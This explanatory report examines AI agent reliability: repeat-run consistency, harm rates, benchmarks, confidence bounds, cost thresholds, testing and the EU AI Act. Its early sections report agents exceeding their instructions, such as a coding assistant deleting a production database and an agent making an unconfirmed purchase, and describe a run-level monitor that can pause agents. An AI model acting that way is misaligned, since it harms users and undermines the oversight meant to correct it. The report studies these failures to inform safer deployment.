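OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and says that training to address this kept the model within its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones minor. Because the replay used known incidents, it is weaker evidence about failures that nobody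 has yet seen.

The report on OpenAI's model is compatible with the finding that newer models break fewer rules on τ-bench, because the tasks differ. A simulated airline request is short and gives a model few ways around a rule, while OpenAI's model worked for long periods on open-ended problems.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

Rabanser and colleagues list several other incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases show that such failures can happen, but estimating how often they do also requires the total number of runs. Ten incidents would be a rate of 1% in a thousand runs, but one in a million in ten million runs.

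Published incident reports don't include the total number of runs, and the incidents are not a random sample of failures. A company can report only what it notices and chooses to disclose. If one company watches its agents more closely than another, it will probably find more incidents even if its agents behave better.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed each of these weaknesses before release. For example, they suggest that asking the New York chatbot the same question repeatedly would have produced conflicting answers. But repetition would not reveal advice that was wrong in the same way every time. The researchers also did not test the systems involved, and choosing the right measure is easier once the failure is known.

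Benchmarks of professional questions, such as the medical and Colombian law tests described earlier, give error rates because they record every attempt. However, they only test answers to prepared questions and do not measure what happens when a doctor or client acts on a model's advice.

A period without incidents is just as hard to interpret if the number of runs is unknown. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. As with repeated answers to a single question, about 300 runs without an incident would rule out only incident rates above roughly 1%, and that assumes the runs were independent and the monitor would have caught every incident.

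## What the evidence implies for deployment

A company that wants to use a reasoning model will usually find many results on text-only benchmarks and few on tasks like its own. Someone might argue from one to the other like this:

1. On text-only benchmarks, reasoning models sometimes reach a correct answer and then lose it.
2. Misread images are therefore not necessary for this failure.
3. It can therefore happen on the company's own text tasks.
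4. It will happen there about as often as on the benchmarks.
5. The company should therefore make the model stop sooner, or not use it.

Several research groups using different methods have found models losing correct answers, so this clearly happens. Caldarella and colleagues added text-only questions to test whether the problem was specific to images, and even a few clear cases without images show that it isn't. Their experiment can't show that images make no difference, because they gave the text questions and the image questions to different models.

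The findings plausibly extend to the company's own tasks, because a model answers a tax question by the same process as a GPQA question. But applying them there needs care, because "losing a correct answer" only has a clear meaning if a grader can mark each answer right or wrong. Caldarella and colleagues say their conclusions are strongest for questions of that kind. They point out that a program can be partly correct, fail hidden tests or improve through later debugging. Similarly, a letter to a customer might get clearer in one draft and lose an important fact in the next.

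A published harm rate is a good reason to test for the failure but a poor estimate of how often it will occur. Published rates on text questions range from about 2% to 33%, depending on the model, the questions and the method. Heavy compression alone raised the rate about sevenfold for one model that Lotfi and colleagues tested, and a different token cap can also change it.

The harm rate is how often a model reaches the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. Even an accurate harm rate wouldn't justify stopping the model sooner, because most stopping rules that researchers have tried also cut off corrections. The rate helps a developer choose a remedy, but the decision to deploy depends on all the wrong answers, because someone who receives a wrong answer is no better off if the right one appeared in the trace.

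### Do benchmarks understate or overstate the risk?

Benchmarks may understate the risk because real tasks are often longer and vaguer than exam questions. Auditing is an example. Earlier studies found that language models do well on certified public accountant exams. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 tasks from the audits of six invented companies, with an average of 179 files per company. The agent had to find the relevant evidence, check recorded amounts against it and fill in a spreadsheet. The best model passed 69.2% of its attempts but passed all eight runs on only 44.4% of the tasks.

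Most of the researchers worked at Modus Audit, a company in this business, so an independent replication would be useful. The scores may be too high, because a spreadsheet passed if it met about ten selected checks, and the researchers warn that it could still contain errors elsewhere.

Harder tasks can reduce repeatability even more than they reduce accuracy. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, such as planning and optimisation problems. Its researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each task, using the agent software Claude Code:

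| Difficulty | Average success on one run | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 tasks) | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium (41 tasks) | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard (34 tasks) | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

Average success fell by about two thirds from easy to hard tasks, while success on all three runs fell by almost nine tenths. The second figure is imprecise because it depends on only one task out of 34. But an operator whose cases are harder than the benchmark's should expect repeatability to drop more than accuracy.

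Benchmarks may also overstate the risk. They count every wrong answer, but in practice a user may notice the mistake or a program may reject it. Some benchmarks deliberately collect questions that models have failed. Newer models may also be more consistent. Google reports significant progress on everyday questions within six months, although Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency stayed low.

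Variation between runs can also be modest. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether models can operate particle physics software. In one trial, ten model setups repeated the same tasks five times, and 82.5% of the combinations of setup and task gave the same result every time. That figure includes tasks that a setup failed every time, so it measures stability, not success. The variation was small compared with the improvement from using a structured format instead of the software's own syntax. For that job, changing the format would probably help more than trying to reduce randomness.

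User review is a weaker safeguard against mistakes than it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Long tasks usually take the most effort to check, so users may be less likely to catch mistakes in them.

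Benchmarks probably understate the risk of deploying reasoning models on long tasks whose results are hard to check, and overstate it for short tasks whose results a program can check.

### Long tasks and clean records

If a task has n steps, the agent must get every one right, and each step has an independent probability p of success, then the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
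|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

A model that answers 99% of single questions correctly may be unsuitable for a task with a hundred such steps. To finish that task 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

The formula counts any error as failure of the whole task, which is often too pessimistic. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 82%.

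Multiplying an average success rate across runs also assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks. If the best model in *FinancialAuditBench* had the same 69.2% chance of passing on each attempt at each task, it would pass only about 5% of the tasks on all eight runs. It actually did so on 20 of the 45 tasks, and it passed 44.5% of attempts on the other 25. Because failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, multiplying the average can greatly underestimate how often a model passes every run of a task.

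Eight successes on a task in the group of 20 are weak evidence that the model is reliable enough for an operator to automate that kind of task. A task with a true success rate of 69%, equal to the model's overall average, would still produce eight successes in a row 5% of the time.

The same reasoning shows how much a clean test record proves. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. For 300 trials,

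(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 1%.

If a model has no failures in testing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

A service that handles 5,000 requests a day could pass a test that limits failures to 1% and still fail 50 times a day.

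The trials must also resemble the cases the system will handle. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives good evidence about those 30 questions, but it does not amount to 300 independent trials of the service. If the model always fails certain kinds of question, the test has only 30 chances to include one, and it could miss a group that makes up as much as 10% of what users ask.

### How many errors are acceptable?

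The acceptable error rate depends on what a mistake costs and on how likely someone is to catch it. Suppose a company uses a model to process expense claims. Each claim that the model handles saves $4 of staff time, after paying for the model and for a quick check of its work. Correcting an error that the check catches costs $5. If the check catches a share d of errors, and each missed error costs L dollars, the average cost of an error is

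(1 − d)L + 5d.

The company breaks even when the error rate times this cost equals $4. The table gives the break-even error rates:

| Cost of a missed error | Check catches 90% | Check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| $20,000 | 0.20% | 0.04% |

If mistakes are cheap and staff check the output well, the company could use a model that is wrong on one claim in seven. If tired or trusting staff catch only half the errors, the same model would lose money. Raising the cost of a missed error to $20,000 lowers the acceptable error rate by a factor of about 80 to 100.

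These rates also determine how much testing the company needs. Processing 300 claims without an error is enough to support either rate in the first row. Supporting a limit of 0.20% takes about 1,500 error-free trials, and 0.04% takes about 7,500. A company that can't run that many trials can try to catch more errors or reduce their cost, for example by holding payments for a day so it can cancel wrong ones.

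The example leaves out correct claims that the check wrongly rejects, which would lower the acceptable rates. It also treats one very bad outcome as equivalent to many small ones with the same total harm. That is reasonable for expense claims but not for actions that could kill someone or bankrupt the company. For those, an operator needs to limit what the system can do, because an average can look acceptable until the rare event happens.

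### Tests before release and after each change

The most useful test is to run the system several times on a sample of the operator's own tasks and grade the answers. Repeated runs show which tasks have mixed results, as 16 test cases did in *AgentLens*. An operator could investigate those tasks or assign them to people, and rely more on the system for tasks it passes every time, like the 15 cases in *AgentLens* that the agent passed on all five runs.

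Running a task repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so the operator still needs correct answers to compare with. When the budget is limited, the operator usually learns more about future cases by testing more tasks than by running each task more times.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more runs than many operators expect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), who ran six configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They calculated that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs (4,500 attempts), and a gain of 1 point about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A company with 100 test cases can detect a serious deterioration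 but not a small one.

The operator should also record whether each response ended because the model stopped, it hit the token cap, a stopping rule closed the trace, or a tool failed. In *HEPToolBench 1.2*, one version of Gemma 4 hit its 4,096-token limit on 20 of 140 responses. Its scores also varied the most of the ten setups, though this doesn't prove that the limit was responsible. Someone who looked only at the scores might replace the model when raising the limit would have been enough. Even with this record, a response that ended normally can still be wrong, and one that hit the cap may have been looping.

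Tests should use the same settings as the deployed system, including the reasoning effort, token cap, compression, prompt and tools. Brown and colleagues found that the handling of unfinished traces alone can greatly change measured accuracy. Even with identical settings, tests of a commercial service can't reproduce every deployment condition, because the customer doesn't control server load or how the provider runs the model.

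Operators should retest the system whenever they change the model, the prompt, the token cap or the stopping rule. They should run the old and new versions on a fixed set of test cases and compare the results case by case, because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals. If developers keep adjusting the system to pass the same cases, the results will gradually become too optimistic, so operators should keep adding recent cases from actual use.

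An early-exit rule should be tested the same way even if it is only meant to save money, because a threshold that works on one kind of question may stop the model before it corrects a mistake on another.

### Abstention, outside checks and human review

A system can abstain from some questions, and the costs that set the acceptable error rate can also set the threshold for abstaining. In the expense example, where a check catches half of the errors and each missed error costs $200, the model should handle a claim only if its answer is more than about 96% likely to be right. Other claims should go to a person.

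This works only if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, which it often failed to do in the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used. An operator can check this by comparing error rates above and below the threshold on its own test cases. The operator would need 76 correct answers in a row above the threshold to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate there is below 3.9%. If the score fails this check, sorting cases by type may work better. For example, a company could automate claims for train tickets and send foreign hotel bills to staff.

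An outside check uses information the model didn't produce. For example, software can run a program's tests, recalculate a total, or confirm that a customer's order exists. A second opinion from the same model can repeat the model's misunderstanding, but an outside check doesn't. Majority voting is a poor substitute for such a check when the sampled answers share the same mistakes. However, an outside check covers only what its designer thought of. A rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price will stop a $5,000 refund for a $50 shirt but not a $50 refund to the wrong person.

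Human review can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, but an operator should measure how well it works. The operator can do this by inserting known errors into the cases reviewers see and counting how many they find. If they find 45 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The inserted errors should look like the model's real ones, because reviewers who spot obvious mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

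The result can also become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of working with it. Reviewers who rarely see errors might also get worse at finding them. The Report suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system, and says that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract some mental shortcuts. A reviewer could, for example, write down an expected answer before seeing the model's. This takes time, so it makes most sense where an error would have serious consequences.

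Actions that are hard to reverse also need to be reviewed and approved in advance, or the agent shouldn't have access to them.

### What the law and published reports require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this.

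Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no number of repeated runs. It also doesn't define consistency, which could mean that accuracy must not decline over the years, or that the system must treat the same case the same way each time. A provider could truthfully report 90% accuracy both for a model that always fails the same 10% of questions and for one that can fail any question.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. But Article 15 instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and repeated-run measures such as pass^k would be obvious candidates.

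The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. One reason it gives is that the technical standards explaining how developers can comply are late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them. Other parts of the Act are already in force, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, prohibited uses and transparency.

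High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An operator who replaces the model inside an older system might bring it under Article 15, but the exemption doesn't define which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Outside these rules, operators depend largely on what developers and researchers choose to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence, so its findings on reliability are general. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises two of them: no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Hogan Lovells' *International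 AI Safety Report 2026* highlights another, the gap between systems' performance in tests and in real use. None of these findings gives an operator a failure rate for a particular model.

Developers describe their own tests in the system card that accompanies a new model. An operator can learn little about repeatability from an accuracy figure in a system card, even one averaged over many runs. To judge repeatability, the operator needs to know how many questions the model got right on every run, how many it got wrong on every run, and how many responses hit the token cap. A developer that has averaged repeated runs already has the first two numbers, so an operator can reasonably ask for them.
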